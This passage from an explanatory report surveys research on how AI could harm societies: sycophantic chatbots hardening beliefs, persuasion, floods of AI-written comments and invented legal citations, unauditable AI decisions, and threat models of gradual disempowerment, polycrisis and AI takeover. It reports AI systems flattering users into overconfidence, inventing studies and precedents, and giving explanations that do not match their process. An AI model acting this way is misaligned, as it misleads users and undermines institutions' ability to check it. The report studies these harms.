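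Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out how a sycophantic assistant would affect a perfectly rational person who does not know it is being agreeable. The person gives each possible explanation a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. They tell the assistant their best guess, and it responds with examples that would be likely if that guess were true, instead of examples that reflect the world. The person mistakes these for independent evidence and grows more confident in the guess with every reply, whether or not it is right.

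Across a whole population, however, the average belief doesn't change. If *p(h)* is the probability people initially give to explanation *h*, and they choose which guess to share in proportion to these probabilities, then the expected probability after the conversation is still *p(h)*. Suppose everyone in a town is 60% sure that a factory is polluting the river. Six in ten people tell the assistant that it is, and four in ten say that it isn't. After long conversations, 60% of the town is nearly certain that the factory is polluting the river and 40% is nearly certain that it isn't. Average confidence is still 60%, so a survey that reported only the average would miss that neighbours who used to share the same doubts now disagree.

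Batista and Griffiths tested part of this with 557 people, who tried to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another sequence that fitted the rule. Of the people who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. Confidence in the GPT-5.1 group rose about as much as it did among people using a chatbot told to be sycophantic. A five-minute number game is very different from politics, and everyone in the experiment used a chatbot. But the results show that an assistant can make people surer of a wrong answer without telling them anything false.

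*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a rational user who talks at length to a sycophantic chatbot. The user could become dangerously confident in a false belief even when the chatbot made no false claims, because true statements can mislead if the chatbot selects only the ones that support a particular conclusion. This could happen even when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so preventing false claims and warning users may not be enough to solve the problem.

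Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied real political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people and four topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought them unbiased. But the researchers had set these chatbots up to agree or disagree, and the same experiments found no effect from standard models, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

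Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that ordinary assistants push people apart. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and deciding whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an assistant or didn't, and then decided. The assistant was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the reverse.

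This is probably because even a flattering assistant mentions some facts and objections the user had not considered. On tasks with a correct answer, the assistant also made people more accurate. A more sycophantic version brought people's views together less, but even that version did not drive them further apart than having no assistant. These were single conversations about problems participants had only just read, so they are weaker evidence about someone who discusses a cherished political belief for months with an assistant that remembers every exchange.

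### How beliefs can converge and harden at once

Belief homogenization makes people's views more alike because they all receive the same default answer. Belief reinforcement drives people apart because the assistant agrees with what each person already thinks, which hardens their views. One assistant can do both, since it can give a moderate answer by default and still agree with anyone who expresses a strong opinion.

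Suppose an assistant's default view of a new carbon tax is neutral, or 50 on a scale of support from 0 to 100. Seven in ten people have no firm opinion and start between 30 and 70. They ask a neutral question and drift towards 50. The others reveal their opinion when they ask, receive arguments that support it, and move from 20 to 10 or from 80 to 90. Most people now think more alike, while the committed minorities are further apart and harder to persuade.

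The two effects can also apply to different parts of the same belief. Supporters and opponents of the tax might all learn to discuss it only in terms of household bills, because the assistant presents it that way, and still become more certain of their opposing conclusions. Public debate would then be both narrower and more bitter.

Which effect is stronger will depend on how far assistants adapt to individuals, how firmly people hold their views and what companies gain from pleasing them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the pull towards agreement was stronger. They also found that users did not want a more sycophantic model, which reduces the commercial reason to build one. People in the political experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots, but the alternative there was a chatbot that openly disagreed, so the two findings are compatible. People may like roughly the amount of agreement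 they already get.

### Are fears of AI misinformation exaggerated?

Sceptics' first argument is that demand for false content is limited. On social media, false and inflammatory content mostly reaches a small group of people who seek it out. These people already have more than they could ever read, so another million AI-written articles would change little. Older media research supports this argument. People tend to choose news that fits their existing views, and fears that algorithms trap them in "filter bubbles" have proved overstated, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge.

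The argument is convincing for mass-produced propaganda but weaker for assistants, which may give a false answer to someone who wants a true one, such as a voter asking when the polls close. Demand does contribute when assistants reinforce mistaken beliefs. A person who wants to believe something no longer needs to find a website that supports it, because the assistant they already use for other tasks may do so.

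Sceptics also argue that the amount of false content is a poor guide to how many people see it. In music, for comparison, the streaming service Deezer has reported that AI-generated tracks make up a large share of its uploads but only a small share of what people play. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a related argument about political content. A message that persuades 3% of its 1,000 readers changes 30 minds, whereas one that persuades 1% of 100,000 changes 1,000. Differences in reach are usually far larger than differences in persuasiveness.

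By the same reasoning, the most popular assistants deserve more concern than the most prolific propagandists. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so a slight slant in its answers would reach far more people than a propaganda site does.

The measured effects on voters are modest. David Rand, one of the researchers behind both the *Nature* and *Science* studies, told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect", although larger than that of campaign adverts. If a tenth of voters had such a conversation and moved two points, average opinion would move by 0.2 points, and most of that would fade. The participants were also volunteers who gave a chatbot their full attention, often for ten minutes or more, which few people would choose to do during an election. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study which found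 that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, but that traditional methods still scale better. Rival campaigns would presumably use the same tools and cancel out some of each other's gains.

A shift of 0.2 points could still decide a very close election. More importantly, rival campaigns don't cancel out the influence of whoever controls the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that a company could tilt a contest by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to it. Sceptics also can't assume that people will discount messages they recognize as AI-written, since labels have not been found to make such messages less persuasive.

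Together, the sceptics' arguments give good reason to doubt that AI-written propaganda or a single persuasive chatbot will transform public opinion. They give less reason to dismiss the concern that assistants people already trust could change opinion slowly, because the experiments have been too short to settle whether this happens.

### AI can also correct false beliefs

The features that make a chatbot persuasive also make it good at correcting mistakes. It can answer a person's particular objection at any hour, without losing patience. Some earlier experiments had shown that talking to an AI can lead people to give up conspiracy theories, though others had shown that it can lead people to adopt them.

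More recent work suggests that a chatbot's ability to correct mistaken beliefs depends on whether people trust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct common misconceptions about economics using the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Perceived bias was also an obstacle in the political experiments on sycophancy. Chatbots that disagreed with people made their views less extreme, but people saw those chatbots as highly biased and preferred the ones that agreed.

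Chatbots may reduce political polarization by defying people's expectations. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that represented the view of their own party or the opposing one. Polarization fell when the chatbot did something unexpected, such as representing the opposing party but agreeing with the participant. The researchers expect that lasting change would take repeated conversations, and people would have to be willing to have them.

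An assistant's overall effect on a society's beliefs is the errors it corrects minus the errors it adds, compared with the sources people would otherwise have used. Someone who used to rely on rumours may become much better informed by switching to an assistant, even if the same switch may leave a reader of a careful newspaper worse informed. Accuracy audits count only the errors an assistant adds, so they cannot show whether it makes people's beliefs more or less accurate overall.

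### When a false narrative would be civilization-level

By the tests in the previous section, a false narrative is a civilization-level harm from AI if it spreads through a society, seriously impairs something the society depends on, and persists despite the usual means of correction, and if AI made a decisive difference.

How many people hold a false belief matters less than what depends on it. Half a country could be wrong about the moon landings without obvious damage to its capacities. But measles spreads so easily that about 95% of people need to be immune to prevent outbreaks, so a false story that led one more family in ten to refuse vaccination could bring the disease back for as long as people believed it. The most dangerous narratives may be those that discredit the people who could correct them, such as judges, statisticians and election officials, because they also weaken a society's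 ability to correct its mistakes.

No documented case meets this standard. The fake Zelenskyy video failed quickly, and the New Hampshire robocalls reached only part of one state. The audits recorded wrong answers given to testers but did not show that the public believed them. The longest follow-up of AI persuasion found a lasting shift of 1.9 points among people who had agreed to take part in a study. To find a civilization-level case, researchers would have to follow a whole population's beliefs for years and estimate what those beliefs would have been without AI, which none of these studies tried to do.

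## How AI could weaken institutions

Courts, government agencies and scientific journals can fail if they receive more work than they can handle or make decisions that nobody can explain, even when the public believes nothing false about them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues organize these failures around an old political science model that treats government as a loop. In the input stage, people tell institutions what they want and know through votes, lawsuits, petitions, comments and everyday contact with officials. In the processing stage, institutions weigh this input and decide. In the feedback stage, they publish their decisions and reasons, which people can challenge and take into account when they next vote or complain.

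Suppose a city plans to cancel its last bus of the evening. Residents write letters, staff summarize them, and the council votes and publishes its reasons. If one reason is that hardly anyone takes the last bus, a nurse can object that the hospital's night shift depends on it. This process works only if the letters can affect the vote and the reasons are clear enough to dispute. In an earlier draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the central danger as institutions continuing to run while what they produce separates from what society wants. The council could keep meeting, voting and publishing reasons while its decisions had less and less to do with the residents.

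Belief homogenization, the narrowing of public debate, can damage the loop before anyone writes a letter. The failures below come later.

### More submissions than staff can read

A small staff can read the appeals and comments that a public office receives because writing them takes time and most people never do it. Even without AI, activists sent so many requests for public records after the 2020 US election that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections to look for documents.

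AI removes most of the effort of writing, but officials often still have a legal duty to consider whatever people send. AI also gives each person a reason to send more. Suppose parents can appeal when a school turns their child down. Once an AI assistant can draft an appeal in a minute, some parents will appeal on three grounds instead of one, and others will copy them to avoid falling behind. Soon every family appeals on three grounds, so none has an advantage and all wait longer for a decision.

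Better-behaved AI would not prevent this, because each appeal may be honest and reasonable. Großmann (2026) argues more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that AI systems can each do what people intend and still cause harm together.

The obvious defences have drawbacks. Software that detects AI-written text makes mistakes, especially after light editing. If it wrongly flagged 2% of human writing, an agency with 50,000 human-written letters would reject 1,000 of them. Fees and longer forms would also reduce the number of letters, but they would mostly deter people with little money or time.

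### Misreading genuine comments

An agency can misunderstand the public even if it has enough staff to read every comment. Suppose it proposes to restrict a pesticide and 10,000 people comment. All are real people, and none breaks any rule. Five hundred of them, such as farmers who have tried the alternatives and nurses who have treated poisonings, know the subject firsthand. The other 9,500 have opinions but little information.

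Before AI assistants, perhaps 80% of the 500 informed commenters and 2% of the other 9,500 would have written a clear, well-organized argument. That makes 400 well-argued comments from informed people and 190 from everyone else, so an official reading one had about a two-in-three chance that its writer knew the subject. If everyone writes with an assistant, all 10,000 comments are well argued and the chance falls to one in twenty, so officials who still treat good prose as a sign of knowledge will usually be wrong.

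AI also makes it harder for an agency to judge how strongly people feel. When anyone can use it to write a forceful letter in a minute, a farmer who could lose the farm and a shopper with a mild preference may sound equally passionate. The agency could then mistake a common but weak preference for strong demand and overlook the few people with the most to lose.

The new comments may be better evidence in one respect, because the old ones came disproportionately from people with time, education and confidence. The agency could also stop relying on style and ask for facts, such as which crops a farmer grows and how the harvest changed after the farmer switched pesticides. Some people would invent answers, so staff would have to check a sample.

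US law gives federal agencies some protection against large volumes of public comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive and puts more weight on the substance of each distinct argument. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, add that proposals rarely attract 100,000 comments. When a file is very large, though, the few useful comments can be hard to find.

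### What happened in two consultations

In June 2025 a regional agency in Southern California considered a fee on gas-powered water heaters and furnaces to reduce air pollution. The agency usually received only a handful of comments on an issue. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reported that this time more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaign software. The agency's board rejected the fee seven to five. The consultant behind the campaign credited CiviClick with making the difference, according to Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*.

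The emails may well have decided such a close vote, and people inside the agency thought the emails had influenced it. But the consultant had a commercial reason to claim credit, and one board member who voted against the fee objected to its cost for households. It is also unclear how much of the text AI wrote. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes similar denials in the San Francisco Bay Area and North Carolina. These cases involve impersonation, which identity checks could catch. The pesticide example is harder to fix because every commenter is genuine.

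Comment totals can also mislead without any AI. Until September 2026, the US government's comment website let anyone who attached a file claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, raised one total from 310 to more than a million in a test. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. Even reading 164,000 comments, at three minutes each, would take one person 8,200 hours, or about four years of work.

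### Content that is cheaper to make than to check

Some institutions exist largely to check what people submit to them, so they are especially exposed to errors that look plausible. The evidence from courts, science and software shows a great deal of extra work, but much less failure by institutions to do their jobs properly.

AI can invent a legal precedent in seconds, and a lawyer or clerk then has to search for a case that doesn't exist. By November 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases involving AI-invented material. In June 2025, the High Court in London criticized lawyers over a claim in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The database mostly records inventions that someone caught, so it doesn't show how many went unnoticed.

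In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on cases that AI had probably invented. One side's lawyer had drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. The trial court had failed at its basic task, and the mistake stood until the appeal corrected it.

Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints to the US consumer finance regulator had increased fivefold by September 2026, and attributes this to ordinary people using AI to file them. The increase alone is weak evidence about AI, because firms that file complaints in bulk for their clients can also raise the total. The increase also may not be harmful if the complaints are justified.

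In science, AI has affected both papers and the reviews used to decide which ones to publish. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21% of about 76,000 reviews for ICLR, a major machine learning conference. In December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* that researchers who appeared to use language models posted about a third more papers on one large preprint site. They also found that complex writing was a sign of better work in papers written without AI help, but of worse work in AI-assisted papers. Reviewers therefore face the same problem as officials in the pesticide example. Neither finding shows that journals now publish worse science.

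Software maintainers often have little spare time for such work. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices. He estimated in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports were worthless AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

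| Institution | Extra work | Loss of function |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Finding invented precedents in hundreds of cases | At least one order based on invented cases, which an appeal overturned |
| Science | More papers, and reviews of uncertain origin | Good writing is a poorer guide to quality; effect on published science unclear |
| curl | Investigating false security reports | Ended its rewards but kept fixing vulnerabilities |
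| Southern California air agency | More than 20,000 emails instead of a handful | Possibly a decision based on a false picture of public opinion |

None of these cases is civilization-level harm. Each affected one organization or one part of a larger system, and in most of them errors could still be corrected. But if the extra work keeps growing, it can stop an institution from functioning. For example, a clerk who spends an hour looking for a precedent that doesn't exist has less time for other cases.

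### Decisions nobody can audit

AI can also make decisions harder to contest. Suppose an AI system denies disability benefits to a man with a bad back, on the grounds that his medical records show he can sit for six hours. That may not be the real reason, because a language model can give a convincing explanation that doesn't match the process behind its answer, and investigators have no reliable way to check. If a human official had made the decision, investigators could question the official under oath and compare the answers with notes and colleagues' accounts.

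An AI system could also make more mistakes than an appeals office can review. A caseworker might decide hundreds of cases a year, whereas an AI system could decide a million. If 2% of those decisions were wrong, there would be 20,000 mistakes, but an appeals office might be able to hear only 5,000 cases a year. The developer may also keep the model's details secret for commercial reasons. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the result unauditable authority, and argue that existing oversight might cope with any one of these problems but not with all of them together.

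People can be opaque too, since a caseworker may act on a hunch and never record it. An AI system is easier to test in some ways. An auditor could submit the same application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name, to check whether the system discriminates, but this would not explain why the man with the bad back lost his claim.

Government is also starting to use AI to write rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that officials expected AI to do 80% to 90% of the work, and that the department's top lawyer thought a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

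Courts can limit the damage by striking down federal rules that are arbitrary or badly explained. Former officials warned that judges might overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). But judges rely heavily on an agency's written reasons. If AI can produce good reasons for almost any decision, a well-argued document no longer shows that anybody at the agency thought it through.

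### Value choices made by model developers

A government that buys an AI model also gets the developer's decisions about which topics the model will discuss, what advice it gives and what it refuses to do. Developers set out many of these choices in documents called constitutions or model specifications. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the resulting shift of authority from elected officials to a few companies "normative centralization".

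Suppose a country has legalized assisted dying, and its health service uses a foreign company's assistant to answer patients' questions. If the assistant answers every question about assisted dying with a crisis line number, patients may never learn what the law allows. No minister chose this policy, and voters can't remove the people who did. Officials might not notice it, whereas a government cut off from an international payment network knows at once that somebody is putting pressure on it.

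Governments can avoid some of this dependence. Many suppliers let customers adjust a model's instructions, and a country with enough computing power can run and modify an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Smaller countries could share the work. But they would still need chips from a few suppliers, and busy officials tend to buy the product that comes with a contract and technical support.

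Someone would also have to decide which values the modified model should follow. One proposal is to ask a representative group of citizens to write its constitution. In experiments, models trained on such a constitution were about as safe as those trained on a developer's and showed less bias. So far, the concern about normative centralization rests more on reasoning about dependence than on measured effects.

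### Losing leverage over governments

Governments respond to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, do jobs and serve in the army. Research on oil-rich states suggests that accountability can weaken when this need does, since governments that get most of their money from oil tend to be less accountable than those that rely on broad taxation.

AI could weaken the same bargain by replacing human labour. If 100,000 clerks run a country's tax and benefits offices, a strike can stop an unpopular policy. If AI does most of the work and only 2,000 clerks remain, a strike achieves much less. The government may then depend more on the companies that supply the AI than on the people it serves.

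In the past, people who lost one kind of power could often use another. Workers without a vote could still strike, for example. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that AI could reduce people's economic, political, military and ideological influence all at once, leaving them no way to push back. This could contribute to gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control over their societies.

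This is the most speculative of the failures because it depends on AI replacing far more human work than it has so far. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a large source of revenue that doesn't depend on taxpayers. But Norway's example may not apply to a heavily automated state, which might not need people to staff its offices, hospitals and army as Norway still does.

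### Does AI destroy institutions by design?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI degrades institutions even when people use it as intended. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine. A court or a hospital is an organization that puts those norms into practice. Institutions survive because people believe in their purpose, and adapt because their members argue about the rules.

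Hartzog and Silbey begin with expertise. They argue that a hospital that gives a task to AI ends up worse off even if the AI does it well, because doctors stop practising the skill and teaching it to newcomers. If the AI does it badly, someone has to find and fix the mistakes. They also claim that AI rarely produces original ideas, which is already out of date, but the argument about lost skills doesn't depend on that claim, since more capable AI would give doctors even less reason to practise.

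AI also removes opportunities to question a decision. A patient whose insurer uses AI to refuse a claim may learn only that the bill has gone up, and can't argue with a rule hidden in software. Staff have fewer chances to object too. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it on.

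Finally, they argue that AI separates colleagues from one another. They cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work for the recipient. As a result, 54% of these workers saw the sender as less creative and 42% saw them as less trustworthy.

Two examples of AI weakening institutions come from government. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration reported that Elsa, an AI system the agency uses in drug approval, invented studies. In the Netherlands, an automated system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud and left them without recourse, a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. The Dutch case is a clear loss of function, because the state failed for years to correct serious mistakes. But the technology was older than today's language models, and harsh rules and officials who ignored complaints were also to blame.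 These cases are good evidence that AI can damage institutions, but they don't show that such damage is inevitable.

Hartzog and Silbey accept that institutions are often slow, expensive and frustrating, and that careful design could in theory make AI useful to them. But they doubt the safeguards would last, because managers under pressure to save money and time would take shortcuts.

Andrew Perlman, a legal scholar, replied in January 2026 that they compare AI with ideal institutions rather than actual ones, according to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* A review of the exchange in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that polls have shown public trust in institutions falling year after year. The baseline should include that decline and existing delays. An AI-assisted court that makes some mistakes may still be an improvement if the alternative is a three-year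 wait.

### How institutions can adapt

Some institutions have already responded to these pressures. Marcum and Haddad published their test of the comment website in July 2026, and the agency that runs the site removed the faulty question on 4 September. Marcum and Haddad don't know whether their work was the reason. The curl project gave up more when it ended its rewards, because the money had also attracted people who found real vulnerabilities.

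Governments could also make deeper changes to how they consult the public. On some consultation platforms, people vote on short statements instead of sending essays, so a thousand AI-written essays would have no effect. The software then groups participants by their opinions and highlights statements that different groups support. Governments can also consult randomly selected panels of citizens, which a campaign can't flood with volunteers. Both methods still require checks that participants are real people.

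Part of the extra load may come from people who could not take part before. Well-organized groups with money have always found it easier to influence officials. AI gives a tenant who writes poorly some of the help that a landlord gets from a lawyer. Kusumegi and colleagues found that language models reduced barriers for scientists whose first language is not English.

Suppose 100,000 families are entitled to help with their rent, but only 60,000 apply because the form is difficult. AI assistants raise the number of applicants to 90,000, and the average wait grows from four weeks to eight. The office now helps 30,000 more families, but someone who looked only at waiting times would conclude that it had got worse.

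AI can also help staff deal with the volume. It could group 164,000 comments by argument, so that officials could read each argument carefully once. In autumn 2025 a researcher used AI tools to find flaws in curl's code, and the curl team made about 50 fixes as a result, even as other people were still sending it worthless AI reports. AI can therefore help an institution as well as burden it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI inherently damages institutions.

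Sorting software also creates a risk, because it determines whose comments people read. If it tends to reject comments in clumsy English, the tenants who have just gained a way to be heard will lose it again. An agency can check for this by having staff read a random sample of the rejected comments.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a new research organization called STABL, argues that institutions need serious reform, though they provide stability while AI transforms society. In the writers' view, the pace of that transformation depends more on people and organizations than on what the technology can do. They reject both the idea that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to change and the approach of treating present institutions as fixed and forcing technology to fit them.

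Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan use medicine as their main example. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They want to ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could make testing faster, where some people would just conclude that trials limit what AI can achieve. They also consider resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to be the most neglected defence against AI risks.

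If organizations do change slowly, an agency will have time to notice problems before AI takes over the agency's decisions. Slow adoption won't protect it from overload, because the public can start using AI to write comments and claims long before the agency is ready to process them. The disagreement between Hartzog and Silbey and their critics therefore depends partly on whether reform can keep up with outside pressure.

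Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* notes that there are detailed plans for building and aligning advanced AI but little discussion of how to prepare society for it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* observes that governments have also been reluctant to invest in resilience. An agency that wants more staff to handle a future surge in claims has to request the money before the surge, when the request is easiest to refuse.

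## How small harms could add up

None of the false narratives or overloaded institutions described so far amounts to civilization-level harm. Most caused diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over people, systems or time that no single case looks serious. If a court wastes an hour looking for each invented precedent, the total harm grows in proportion to the number of cases. But it can grow much faster if the wasted hours also leave the court less able to catch the next mistake.

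Researchers have proposed three accounts of how small harms from AI could add up. All three end in existential catastrophe, but harm can be civilization-level without being that severe, and the same mechanisms could also produce milder outcomes.

### A weakened society meets a shock

People who worry about existential risk from AI usually imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually wear down a society's resilience until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

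Different AI systems first cause local disruptions, none of them very serious. These spread along existing connections, for example from financial markets to politics, and amplify one another where they meet. As they build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to worsen existing problems than to fade. Eventually, even a modest shock can start a cascade in which each failure causes the next.

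Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, and hackers can break into household devices. Mass surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Unstable markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

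The scenario shows how separate harms could combine, but the attack that triggers the collapse is itself large. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even without the accumulated damage, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from that damage and how much from the attack.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a decline that needs no shock at all. Their argument consists of six claims:

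1. The economy, governments and culture serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, people lose both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
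4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a company uses its wealth to influence the law.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument rests mostly on the idea that institutions serve people because they depend on them. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café sells coffee because its customers can pay for it, and most of them can pay because they have jobs. If AI did the work instead, people would lose their wages and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Governments would also need citizens less, so citizens would lose leverage over them.

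Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. An ideology that AI systems could spread without human followers might survive the damage it caused.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in how governments use their power. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems can outbid them. Relative disempowerment would be easy to overlook, since incomes and economic growth could both be rising.

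Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to pay everyone an income. People can then live without wages, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people's eventual loss of influence would be effectively irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

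Losing skills could speed up the process. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that see human deliberation as an expensive delay and hand more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making such decisions and become less able to challenge the ones AI makes.

### Harms that make one another worse

A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) applies the idea to AI using three premises. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the spread of biological weapons. The second is that these harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of the individual harms. The third is that the total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe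 or to be one.

Bales supports the premise about interaction by pointing out that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the government. Repeated emergencies can use up staff and money, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people may have little reason to fix problems they can pay to avoid, for example by using private hospitals when public ones shut down. Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

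The catastrophe could take several forms. A few people, companies or countries might gain lasting control over everyone else. Competition might push organizations to hand most important decisions to AI, with nobody able to take them back. Or AI systems might seize power deliberately, which would be easier in a society already in disarray.

Bales looks only at how things could go wrong, as engineers do before a space mission, but accepts that some interactions could reduce harm. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other problems. The model therefore gives a reason to study polycrisis but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

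### Where the accounts differ

| Account | Main cause | How it ends | Can society recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative hypothesis | Disruptions from many AI systems wear down resilience | A shock starts a cascade of failures | Yes, before the final shock, though less and less easily |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces the human work that institutions need | People lose influence, possibly while the economy grows | Yes, at first, but people gradually lose the means to do it |
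| Polycrisis model | Separate harms weaken society's response to one another | Extreme concentration of power, loss of control to AI, or an AI takeover | Possibly, until one of these endings becomes permanent |

These differences affect what counts as evidence. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, there should be signs of strain, such as institutions taking longer to recover from each disruption. Under gradual disempowerment, public services could run better than ever while citizens had less and less say in them. Ten years without a serious blackout would therefore be mildly reassuring about accumulative risk but not about gradual disempowerment.

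The best precautions against sudden and gradual harm also differ. Backup power stations would help a society survive a shock, but they would not make a government depend on its citizens.

### A toy model of damage and repair

A simple model can illustrate how small harms might add up to a sudden failure. Its numbers are invented, so it can't predict anything about a real society.

Let *C* be a society's capacity to function, from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (full working order). In each period, which could be a year, it changes by

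*rC*(1 − *C*) − *L*

Here *L* is the damage done in each period and *r* is the strength of repair. Repair depends on 1 − *C* because an undamaged society has nothing to fix, and on *C* because repair takes working courts, competent officials and reliable information. Repair is therefore greatest, at *r*/4, when half the capacity remains.

Suppose *r* is 0.10, so the most a society can repair in one period is 0.025. If damage is 0.024, repair can balance it, and capacity settles at 0.6. If damage is about 8% higher, at 0.026, repair can never keep up, and capacity falls until the society fails.

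The decline would be hard to recognize at first. Starting from 0.6, capacity would still be 0.58 after ten periods and about 0.5 after eighty. The loss per period would shrink from 0.002 to 0.001 over that time, so people might reasonably conclude that the worst was over. The decline would then speed up, and capacity would reach zero after a little more than 200 periods.

In the model, gradual damage can also make a society vulnerable to shocks. When damage is 0.024, repair can keep up only while capacity is above 0.4. A society that has settled at a capacity of 0.6 will recover from a sudden loss of 0.1, but a loss of 0.3 will start a decline that it can't stop unless damage falls.

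| Damage per period | Capacity settles at | Capacity below which it fails | Sudden loss needed to reach that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.016 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.021 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.024 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An increase in damage from 0.021 to 0.024 illustrates the accumulative hypothesis because it reduces capacity by only a seventh but halves the size of the shock needed to destroy the society.

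In the polycrisis model, two harms each do damage of 0.012 per period. Either one alone would reduce capacity from 1 to about 0.86, a loss of 0.14. Together they reduce it to 0.6, a loss of 0.40, which is well above the 0.28 you would get by adding the two separate losses.

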